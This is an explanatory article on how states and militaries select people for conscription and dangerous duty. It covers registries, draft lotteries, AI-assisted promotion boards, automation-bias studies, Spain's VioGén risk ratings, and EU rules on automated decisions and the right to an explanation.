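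Enforcement has since become more common, though it is still uneven. Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* reports that after September 2025 many men left the country without trouble despite notices barring them from leaving. In March 2026 lawyers heard of border guards stopping more men at airports, and of other men who could not get a driving licence or complete a property transfer. On the morning of 30 November the Movement of Conscientious Objectors received dozens of calls about new restrictions, some from men who had missed a summons date in January, according to Klerk.ru's *Военкоматы стали чаще вводить ограничения за неявку по электронным повесткам* (2026).

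A restriction formally takes effect only when the commissar signs it. Klerk.ru describes a reservist who was notified of restrictions that nobody had imposed, and whose driving licence was still valid. A man can appeal through the state services portal, but if he had no good reason for failing to appear, he may have to report in person to get the restrictions lifted. Sending someone else to deal with the enlistment office has also become harder. Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) reports that notaries in Moscow and the Samara region had refused to certify powers of attorney unless the men proved that they had no pending summons.

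As far as is publicly known, little of this software selects who serves. Doctors and draft boards still decide whether a man is fit or exempt. The registry has changed the consequences of not turning up, which fall on men whose fitness nobody has yet examined.

### A court case that may no longer stop the call-up

For more than 20 years, Russian conscripts have been able to suspend a draft board's decision by appealing it. They can appeal to a higher board and then to a court, and under the law the decision "is suspended" until the court's ruling takes effect. On 10 March 2026, twelve deputies from the ruling party introduced bill No. 1170412-8, which would change those words to "may be suspended by the court". Kommersant's *Повестка в армию главнее повестки в суд* reports both wordings.

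It is unclear whether the bill has become law. Nikitinsky (2026) explained its likely effects in *On the law on conscription* the day after its introduction, when it was still a bill. Meduza called the change "a recently announced law" in its spring explainer on the year-round draft, but gave no signing date.

The deputies presented the bill as a technical correction to match conscription law to the general code for cases against public bodies, which lets judges suspend a decision but does not require them to. Arseny Levinson, a lawyer, told Kommersant that there was no conflict to correct, because conscription law deliberately gives a stronger guarantee. He added that Russian courts are reluctant to grant interim protection. Grigory Sverdlin, who founded an organisation that helps men avoid service, said in The Insider's *Власти решили лишить призывников автоматической защиты от отправки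 в армию* that judges would side with the enlistment offices, leaving conscripts to fight their cases from inside the army.

The bill's lead sponsor, Andrei Kartapolov, also had a practical complaint. He had said that up to 5,000 men a year appealed and courts decided only 64 per cent of the cases before the call-up season ended. Some men certainly used the delay to escape service. But 5,000 appeals is fewer than two for every 100 men called up in 2025, and parliament had already dealt with most of the problem. Since October 2025 a draft decision has stayed valid for a year instead of lapsing with the season, so a weak appeal now only postpones service.

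Removing the suspension could do much more harm because, as Nikitinsky points out, some men might die before a court heard their case. Officials say that conscripts do not fight in Ukraine, but Meduza reports that the army posts some to border areas within reach of drones and missiles, and that commanders press many to sign contracts that can take them to the front. In March 2026, 101 conscripts asked Sverdlin's organisation for help to desert.

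### The United States: a register without a draft

The United States has conscripted nobody since 1973, but nearly all men aged 18 to 25 must register with the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft. A law signed on 18 December 2025 transfers the task of registering them to the agency, which is to find them in other federal agencies' data. El Cronista gives the starting date as 18 December 2026. (Some accounts say the 19th.)

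The agency may not be ready to start automatic registration on schedule. It sent a proposed rule for White House review on 30 March 2026, withdrew it on 23 July without explanation, and had not submitted another by mid-November. Edward Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, notes in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026) that new forms alone need 60 days of public comment and then another 30. He suspects that the White House wanted to avoid publicity about a draft during an unpopular war with Iran. Neither chamber's version of the next defence bill would delay the start. In early December, Collins, a Texas newspaper editor, still gave the 18th as the scheduled date in *Automatic Selective Service System to begin this month*. For now, men still have to register themselves.

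The change is fairly small. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories already register men automatically in some form, for example when they get a driving licence. Chrissy Houlahan, a Democratic member of Congress who introduced the measure with a Republican colleague, argued that it would save money and make the law easier for men to obey. The agency expects to spend about $6 million on the new system.

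The procedure for handling wrong records is unclear, and would presumably have to be set out in a new rule. Federal data could include a man whose student visa exempts him, or list a man at an address he left years ago. A man who is registered automatically may have to look himself up on the agency's website to find out whether he has a record, whereas a man who fills in his own form already knows.

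A draft would also reverse which kind of error does more harm. In peacetime, a man missing from the list can be denied a federal job or have his citizenship delayed, while an unnecessary entry does little harm. In a draft, an unnecessary entry could lead to an induction order for someone who owes no service.

Before anyone on the register could be called up, Congress and the president would have to authorise a draft. A lottery of birth dates would then set the order of call-up, starting with men who turn 20 that year. Doctors would decide who was fit, and local boards who was exempt. The agency is also preparing for a draft closer to selection by ability. Hasbrouck reports that the agency's exercises in January 2026 gave priority to a "special-skills" draft of men and women up to the age of 45, who might include welders, linguists, air traffic controllers and cyber security specialists.

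### Germany: volunteers first

Germany's new military service law, in force since January 2026, relies on volunteers but prepares for a shortage of them. The Bundestag's *Bundeswehr erfasst Daten von Wehrpflichtige automatisiert* (2026) reports that the armed forces automatically retrieve the data of men liable for service from local residents' registers. They also write to 18-year-olds to ask whether they would be willing to serve, and only men are required to answer.

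The next step is a medical examination, which will be compulsory for men from July 2027. ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) reports that hundreds of people had received summonses by the summer of 2026, including men with no interest in serving. Up to this point, people are called under a rule and a doctor decides who is fit, but nobody has to become a soldier. Compulsory service would need another vote in parliament. If it were approved and more men were available than the armed forces needed, officials could draw lots.

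That vote does not look imminent. The armed forces have about 190,000 soldiers, the most in 13 years. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in ZDFheute's *Rückkehr zur Wehrpflicht* that there would be no need to discuss conscription if volunteers kept coming at the present rate. To reach the target of 260,000 by the mid-2030s, the armed forces have to keep recruiting at that rate. In Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Doch Wehrpflicht?*, Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs parliament's defence committee, said that Germany must return to conscription if too few people volunteer, and that he wanted the debate now.

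### Conscientious objection

A conscientious objector refuses military service, or at least the use of weapons, on grounds of belief. In all four countries, an official or a board decides whether to accept an objector's claim. The countries differ in when people can make a claim and what happens to them while they wait for a decision.

Germans can apply for conscientious objector status long before any call-up. Between January and October 2026 the responsible federal office received 16,869 applications, compared with 3,879 in the same months of 2025, according to Reuters' *SPD-Fraktionsvize Möller hält Wehrpflicht-Debatte vorerst für beendet* (2026). The German Peace Society, a pacifist organisation, says most came from people who had never served, and sees the rise as growing opposition to militarisation. That may be part of the reason, but a compulsory letter from the army also makes 18-year-olds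 think about a question that most of them could previously ignore, and applying early settles it while nobody is in danger. The society linked a smaller rise among reservists to a bill that would stop them from refusing to attend exercises.

In Russia, a man who wants alternative civilian service has to convince a conscription commission. *Faith forbids him to take up arms, kill, or take oaths*, a report by the religious-freedom news service Forum 18, describes several Baptists who tried. A district commission in the Kemerovo region rejected Sergey Myalik, but a higher commission accepted him. Courts in the Krasnoyarsk region twice ruled against another Baptist, Zakhar Asmalovsky. The two commissions' disagreement about Myalik is a good reason not to send anyone to a unit before the final decision. The bill on court challenges would remove that protection.

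Registration for the American draft involves no decision about conscience. A man can claim objector status only after a draft has begun and he is due for induction, so local boards would hear these claims when they are busiest. El Cronista's *US citizens and immigrants must register for the military draft* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that the register would also supply people for alternative service.

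Some men have refused to register as an act of conscience, risking up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, although prosecutions are rare. Automatic registration removes that risk, but it also takes away their chance to refuse. *Automatic Draft Registration* (2026), from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, calls automation "entrenchment" and urges Congress to abolish the register. A modest improvement would be to let a man record an objection when he learns that the agency has registered him, even if no board considers it until there is a draft.

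### Lottery or score

Germany's possible lottery would give every fit person an equal chance of being sent, while Sweden ranks people by test results to select those who seem most likely to do the job well.

Suppose an army needs 10,000 people and has 30,000 who are medically fit. A test divides them into three equal groups. At the job, 5 per cent of the top group would fail, compared with 10 per cent of the middle group and 15 per cent of the bottom group.

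| Ranking rule | Chance of service: top third | Middle third | Bottom third | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among everyone fit | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1,000 |
| Lottery among the top two-thirds | 50% | 50% | 0% | 750 |
| Highest scores first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 500 |

Choosing the people with the highest scores halves the number of failures. That is a strong argument for selecting by score when one person's mistake can kill the rest of a crew, because conscripts have not agreed to serve beside someone who can't do the job. Selecting by score also gives some protection to the weakest candidates, who may be the most likely to die.

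But the whole burden then falls on the people who did well. This gives unwilling conscripts a reason to do badly on purpose, which anyone can do on a memory test. If enough people do, the army will end up selecting for honesty instead of ability. Underperforming does not improve anyone's chances in a lottery, although people can still try to get out of it beforehand. If 3,000 of the 30,000 obtained exemptions they did not deserve, everyone else's chance of service would rise from 33 to 37 per cent.

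The case for the score also depends on how well it predicts, and the evidence from pilot training showed that aptitude tests can be rather weak. With a weaker test, the difference between 1,000 failures and 500 would shrink, but some people would still have a 100 per cent chance of being sent and others none. An army could then impose a very unequal burden for a small gain.

For ordinary conscripts, the middle row seems the easiest to defend. The army sets the cut-off at what the job requires and draws lots among everyone above it. The cut-off must not be higher than that, because every increase shifts danger onto the people still in the draw. The army has less choice with specialists. If it needs a welder, it has to pick someone who can weld, but it could still draw lots among the welders.

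Conscripts picked by score can ask for the reason and dispute it. A lottery provides no such reason, so conscripts picked by lot can dispute only whether the draw was fair.

### The draft lottery of December 1969

On 1 December 1969, during the Vietnam War, the Selective Service System drew lots to decide the order in which it would call up men born from 1944 to 1950. Officials wrote each of the 366 possible birthdays on a slip of paper and put it in a plastic capsule. They numbered the dates from 1 to 366 in the order drawn, starting with 14 September. In 1970 the agency called men with numbers up to 195.

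The capsules were badly mixed. Officials put January's in a box, added February's and mixed the two, then did the same with each later month, so January's capsules were mixed 11 times and December's only once. After someone shook the box a few times, officials poured the capsules into a deep glass bowl, and the people drawing took many of them from near the top.

Birthdays late in the year tended to be drawn too early. In a fair draw, each month's average number should be around 183.5, but January's was 201 and December's was 122. The agency called men born on 26 of December's 31 days, but on only 14 of January's. Across the whole year, the correlation between date and number was about −0.23. A fair draw would produce a correlation at least that far from zero roughly once in 60,000 tries. The statistician Stephen Fienberg set out the evidence in *Science* in 1971.

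The bias toward sparing men born in January was unintentional, and nobody watching the televised draw could have seen it. People found it because the agency had published all 366 results, so anyone could average them by month. A score based on confidential files would have been much harder to check. The discovery did not help the men born in December, because the agency let the results stand.

For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials used two drums, one for dates and one for numbers. Statisticians at the National Bureau of Standards used random-number tables to set the order for loading the capsules.

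A lottery today would presumably run on a computer, which can shuffle a list far better than a person can mix a box of slips by hand. But a programmer could leave people off the list by mistake, and an official could run the draw several times and keep the result he preferred. To guard against both, the agency could publish its program and the number of eligible people beforehand, and take the program's starting number from a public event that no official controls, such as a televised draw of numbered balls. Anyone could then rerun the program and check the order. If the lottery ranked birthdays, as the American one did, the agency could publish the complete result without naming any conscripts.

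## Whether human review of a score changes the outcome

Unlike a lottery draw, a score can be wrong about a particular person, so organisations that select people by score usually promise that a human makes the final decision. Someone usually does sign the decision, but how often the reviewer changes the result depends on which files they read and whether those files contain anything that could show the score to be wrong.

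### Who reads which files

A person can read each file alongside the model's score and then decide. The model can also be used to remove cases before anyone reads them, so that people choose only among the rest. Or the score can determine the outcome of every case unless someone objects.

The example of a thousand applicants shows how much the arrangement matters. The model flagged 260 people, of whom 180 would fail, and rejected 740, of whom 20 would have succeeded. Suppose reviewers spot half of the model's errors in the files they read and add none of their own, which is a generous assumption, and that one person in ten objects when the model decides by default.

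| Arrangement | Files a person reads | False selections corrected (of 180) | False rejections corrected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises on every case | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Model removes cases first | 260 | 90 | 0 |
| Model decides unless someone objects | 100 | 9 | 1 |

If the algorithm rejects some candidates before the board reviews the rest, every false rejection is permanent, but the board has more time for each remaining file. In 40 hours, it can spend just over two minutes on each of 1,000 files, or more than nine minutes on each of 260. With nine minutes per file, reviewers might well catch more than half of the false selections. Rejecting some candidates first could therefore be worthwhile if wrongly sending someone is much worse than wrongly turning someone away.

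Deciding by default does badly in both columns of the table, and it would probably do worse in practice, because the people who object would not be a random tenth. A volunteer whom the model wrongly selects gets the mission he asked for, so he has little reason to object.

### What the Army and the Air Force leave to their boards

Promotion boards choose the people who will lead others on dangerous missions, and the US services have said a fair amount about the software they are introducing.

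The Army's enlisted promotion boards review thousands of records, and have had to give a merit score even to soldiers with no prospect of promotion. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* describes a plan, announced in autumn 2025, to use an AI tool to screen out such soldiers early. The Army is trying the tool on boards for non-commissioned officers and would need new authority from Congress to extend it to officers. Colonel Tom Malejko, who runs talent analytics at the Army's personnel command, said that people would be part of each step and could override the computer.

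Officials described two different functions. The algorithm checks prerequisites, such as whether a soldier has attended a required course, which any clerk could confirm. It also scores evaluation reports. If the Army uses those scores to decide who is "not competitive", it is predicting what the board would have thought, and the board will never see the files that could prove the prediction wrong. MeriTalk reports that a team reviews each step of the AI's recommendation. That would help a great deal if the team reads the files of people the tool has removed, but neither account mentions anyone doing so.

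The Army had already used a similar algorithm for four years to decide which officers to invite to a board that selects commanders. One year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because of the wording in their branch's evaluation reports, and staff had to invite more than 30 people it had missed. Wrongful exclusions have since fallen to fewer than five a year, according to MeriTalk. Major General Hope Rampy, who heads the personnel command, attributed the improvement to retraining.

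Staff found fewer than five. Leaving out a whole branch is easy to notice, because somebody will ask where the intelligence officers are. If the algorithm left out 30 officers scattered across the Army, each because of an unusual career, perhaps nobody would notice, and retraining it on those records would teach it to do the same again. The algorithm's earlier mistake arose from the wording of the reports, so ignoring names, ranks and branches, as the new tool does, would not have prevented it.

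The Air Force describes a use closer to advice on every case. David Wolfe, its senior enlisted leader, said in May 2026 that it was "not letting AI pick" officers but was automating background work to make records easier for people to assess, according to Military Times. If every file still reaches the board, no officer is ruled out before a person sees the file. However, Military Times also lists screening and ranking for promotion boards among the new uses Wolfe mentioned. Giving a board its files in ranked order is a form of advice about whom to promote, and if the board runs short of time, the files at the bottom will get the least attention.

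### What a board may consider

*Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules for officer promotion boards. The report comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. A board has at least five officers, who swear to act "without prejudice or partiality". Only the secretary of their service may address them in person on anything beyond administration. All other information must be in writing, go to every member and enter the board's record. Since 2013, Pentagon policy has also let boards consider "automated computer summaries" of an officer's official record.

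It is unclear how much the word "summaries" covers. Gelder and colleagues imagine a board choosing which captains to promote to major. Each member receives the predicted probability that a captain will complete a major's key assignments, qualify for command years later, and stay for at least five more years. No service used such measures at the time, and Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that they go well beyond how anyone then interpreted the policy. These predictions are hard to call a summary of the captain's record, because they depend on how other people's careers turned out. A captain with an unusual background could lose a promotion because of how those other officers fared.

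The case for giving boards these numbers is that members can't absorb every file in the time they have, so they miss things, get tired and let their criteria shift as they go. A common set of measures would at least stay the same from one day to the next.

But showing board members a prediction could also weaken one of the board's existing safeguards. On an Air Force board, members score each file from one to ten without conferring, and have to discuss it if the highest and lowest scores are more than two points apart. If they had all seen the same prediction first, their scores would probably cluster around it and they would discuss fewer files. The board would look more consistent, although all its members might be making the same mistake.

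Another fictional case in the report concerns the Marine Raiders, for whom a real data project began in 2019. A model identifies marines with at least a 75 per cent chance of completing selection and training, and recruiters concentrate on them. The share of enlisted candidates who become Raiders rises from the real figure of 20 per cent to an invented 45 per cent. Human review still matters here because recruiters can approach other marines, and everyone faces the same course, where instructors can fail the people the model was wrong about.

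Commanders in the story then consider letting marines with a predicted chance above 95 per cent skip the assessment course and go straight to the nine-month training course. For those marines, the model would be making the decision. The Raiders would also have no assessment results for them, and so would lose an early chance to find out whether the model was overconfident.

Gelder and colleagues think it may be a long time before anyone considers automating many personnel decisions. They worry more that people will in effect give up their role by accepting an algorithm's output uncritically.

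### How often people follow wrong advice

When people agree with a model, they may be showing automation bias, or the model may be right. An experiment can separate the two by controlling when the advice is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used this approach to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

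In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Those percentages include rounds when the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill at the task.

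Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI by a wide margin. The analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer, and to count cadets who sensibly kept that answer as having rejected the advice, although Kahn and colleagues describe it as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about 524 of them with AI advice. Random advice would contradict them in only half of those, but the analysis has 516 rounds.

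The researchers suggest that military education may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, though they say they can't prove it. Timing may also explain it, since the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Another possible reason is that the cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which supports the researchers' explanation.

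The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of the time) than when testing was supposedly still under way (4.6 per cent). Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate. An organisation that calls its model "validated" may therefore make its reviewers more likely to follow the model's advice, whatever the validation consisted of.

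An earlier experiment, which supplied the public sample, suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more deferential to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the nine countries. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the estimated chance of switching their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake.

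If learning about AI causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make reviewers worse by giving them confidence in a model before they know its weaknesses. The Navy has put about 500 sailors through an AI orientation class, and the Air Force is preparing to train everyone to a basic level. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not teach anyone, so the effect of a course is a guess until someone tests it.

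More accurate models may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when an automated system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen the model get 200 files right has less reason to read the next one closely.

Both over-trust and distrust of automated systems have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn note that defaulting to the automated settings was established practice. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

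Reviewing a selection score is harder than the tasks in these experiments. A cadet could look at the wing again, but a reviewer cannot tell from a file whether a captain will be a good battalion commander in six years.

### What Spanish police do with a risk rating

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. They have made more than seven million assessments, far more than any experiment could provide. An officer fills in a questionnaire, marking each risk factor as present, absent or unknown. The system then calculates a risk level, which the officer can override. The risk level determines how much protection the woman gets.

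Police in Spain seldom change the risk rating an algorithm gives in a domestic violence case. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports officials' estimate that police accept the rating about 95 per cent of the time. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports the same figure from Eticas, an auditing company, though it was based on limited data. The data were limited because Spain's interior ministry had not approved Eticas's offer of a free internal audit. The company instead used interviews with survivors and public records, as BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* explains.

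Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, which took place between 2010 and 2022 according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. In 55 of the 98, VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. According to the ministry's own figures, 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported further harm.

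The ratings may have had some value despite the 55 deaths. By January 2025 the system had covered more than 831,500 women, of whom partners had killed about three in every 10,000, and no questionnaire could identify most of those cases without very many false alarms. The share of women rated low also matters. If it was 80 per cent, women with higher ratings were still about three times as likely to be killed as women with low ratings.

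The 95 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because officers ought to accept ratings that are right. It would be evidence of automation bias only if they had also accepted ratings that other evidence contradicted, and checking that would require reviewing the files.

A second reviewer may not help if he relies on the same rating as the first. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother, Itziar P., who asked a judge to stop her daughters' father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls.

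The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*, in force since 30 June 2025, abolished VioGén's lowest rating, "no appreciable risk", because some women who received it were later attacked, some of them seriously. Each of the remaining levels (low, medium, high and extreme) carries compulsory protective measures, according to the ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). The system also sends the judge a separate warning about any case it classes as potentially lethal. It uses no machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change as results come in. After a killing, a specialist police unit must add a report on the case to the system, and the ministry has set up a committee to examine the circumstances of each killing.

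Removing the label "no appreciable risk" may improve human review, although it does not make the prediction more accurate. An officer or judge who sees "low" instead has more reason to look further into the case.

Under the new rules, officers can raise the automatic rating if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire doesn't cover, but they can't lower it. The instruction gives the officer the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system, but in practice an officer who thinks the rating is too high has to leave it until the next assessment. That restriction seems reasonable when a false alarm wastes police time and a missed danger may lead to a death. An army could adopt a similar rule by letting reviewers take people off the list for a mission but not add anyone the model had rejected. This would reduce false selections but not false rejections.

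### Does a promise of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that promises of human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that rely on such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to tell good advice from bad, and often override the algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

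Green argues that, because of this failure, requiring human review can lead a government to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. The government may hesitate to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes about people's lives, but a guarantee that a human will check every decision appears to meet that objection. The oversight then makes the system legitimate without making it safer, and it supplies an official to blame. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both.

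The usual reply is that human judgement alone is often worse. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of statistical rules. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. The promotion boards that Gelder and colleagues describe, with their tired members and drifting criteria, fit this pattern. AlgorithmWatch reports that, despite VioGén's failures, nobody thinks things would be better without it.

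If a model is more accurate than the people checking it, that is a good reason to use the model but a poor reason to trust their review, because their overrides may on average make the decisions worse. Green does not claim that officials do better on their own. His argument and the reply to it both leave open how well the reviewer and the model do together, which still needs to be measured.

A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if he can catch the rare disaster. A model trained on service records won't account for the death of a pilot's brother last week. A commander who knows about it can keep the pilot on the ground, and that decision may matter much more than the commander's judgement about the other 99 pilots.

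### How to check the reviewers

An organisation can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. They may still change their minds when they see it, as participants did in the aircraft experiments, but the organisation will know how often the score changed their judgement and in which direction. This takes longer than checking a score they can already see, and it is impossible for files that a model has removed before review.

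People can check the rejected files by reading a random sample. In the example of a thousand applicants, the model rejected 740 people, 20 of them wrongly. A reader who took 50 of the 740 files at random would have about a one in four chance of missing all 20. With 100 files, the chance would be about one in 20. So if a reader finds no wrongly rejected applicants in a sample of 100, that is fairly good evidence that the model has not wrongly rejected many more than 20 people, provided the reader can recognise a good candidate from the file. Readers should not know which files the model rejected, so the sample needs to be mixed with files that passed.

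Recording overrides is easier than learning from them. An override rate of 5 per cent could mean that reviewers are not paying attention or that the model is good, and only the results can show which. Selective labels also limit what the results can show, because the organisation will find out how someone does if a reviewer sends them despite the model's rejection, but not whether someone a reviewer took off a mission would have failed. The record will therefore be more informative about the reviewer's risks than about his caution, and an organisation that judges him by it may lead him to stop taking risks.

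Setting a minimum time per case prevents the worst kind of rubber-stamping, although a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The organisation should base the minimum on a test. It could take old files with known outcomes, attach wrong scores to some of them, and measure how long reviewers need to catch most of the errors. If they need 12 minutes per file, a board with 40 hours can review 200 files and should not claim to have reviewed more.

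## Explanation and appeal before the harm is done

Even a reviewer with 12 minutes per file can miss errors that only the person in the file would recognize, such as half the medical notes belonging to a cousin with the same name. To get the mistake corrected, that person has to find out that a score exists, learn what went into it, and reach somebody who can change the result before the departure date. European law helps a good deal with the first two steps, but neither European nor American rules on automated decisions guarantee that anyone will hear the case in time.

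### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

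An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, that law must provide the safeguards, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that they must include at least these three safeguards.

Under the GDPR, a fully automated decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Selection for dangerous work nearly always involves health data, so a contract alone will rarely be enough. Consent is also doubtful when refusing it ends the application, because people must give it freely. Legislation is therefore the safest basis for a public body, and a legislature can pass a law authorising an automated call-up.

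The GDPR is slow for anyone with a departure date. An organisation has a month to answer a request for information and can extend that by two more months, and Article 22 does not stop the decision from taking effect in the meantime. Article 18 comes closest to providing a pause, because an organisation must generally stop using data while it checks a claim that they are inaccurate, though it can continue for reasons of important public interest. That could help the man with his cousin's medical notes, but it would not help someone who was wrongly scored from correct data.

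In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, as EduVerse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles keep strict limits on automated decisions that use health and other sensitive data. They allow most other automated decisions, provided people can still get human intervention and contest the result.

### When the score is already the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the model recommends. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's SCHUFA ruling, makes that harder. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method,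 but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

The judges applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and according to the German court, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A score that plays such a "determining role" is therefore an automated decision.

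Under a narrower reading of Article 22, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

For selection, this means examining how people treat bad scores separately from how they treat good ones. Suppose that a model recommends 260 of 1,000 applicants, and that a board reads those 260 files and turns down 60 of them. The score alone decided the outcome for the other 740 applicants, because the board never opened their files. Someone who saw only that the board followed the model in 94 per cent of all cases might mistake this for independent judgement.

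The ruling applies less clearly to an organisation that produces its own scores. The judges were concerned about an arrangement with three parties, in which the person scored might get an explanation from neither company, and an air force that builds its own model can't claim not to know how it works. Still, if no human looks at a rejected file, the rejection seems to be solely automated on any reading. A board that looks at every file and almost always agrees with the model is a harder case, because the court did not set a percentage of agreement above which the model's advice counts as a decision.

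### What the explanation has to contain

The other important ruling began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet why, the company gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

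The Court of Justice took a different approach in its February 2025 judgment (available free on BAILII). It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges said people need the explanation because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

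They suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For example, the pilot-training formula from Giddings's thesis gave a 24-year-old who had never flown, with a dominance score of zero, a 92 per cent chance of completing the course. If the cut-off were 93 per cent, the air force could tell her that she would have met it if she had flown for about 98 hours or been about three years older.

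Both statements are true, and they are useful for different reasons. If she has flown 100 hours and the record omits them, she can see from the first statement exactly what to correct. The second gives her nothing to correct, but it shows that the model counts her youth against her, and she may have grounds to challenge that rule. An organisation free to choose between them would probably send the first.

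Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations of this kind, produced after a decision, can give the people concerned a false impression of control and so shift responsibility onto them. A candidate who hears that 98 hours would have been enough may conclude that she should have found the money for flying lessons, rather than question whether the cut-off made sense. They favour models that people can understand directly, which would also make it harder to pick a convenient explanation afterwards.

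Companies often refuse to explain a score, claiming that the method is a trade secret. Under the 2025 judgment, an organisation that makes this claim has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that a country can't pass a law that lets trade secrets defeat the right of access as a rule. Armies could use the same arrangement for military secrets, although the judgment doesn't require them to.

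### The AI Act's rules for recruitment

Article 22 gives little protection to someone whose score a human board has really considered. The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases because it also applies to systems that only assist a decision. Annex III of the act lists several uses of AI in employment as high-risk, including recruitment, promotion, performance evaluation and task allocation. It also lists software for triaging emergency patients.

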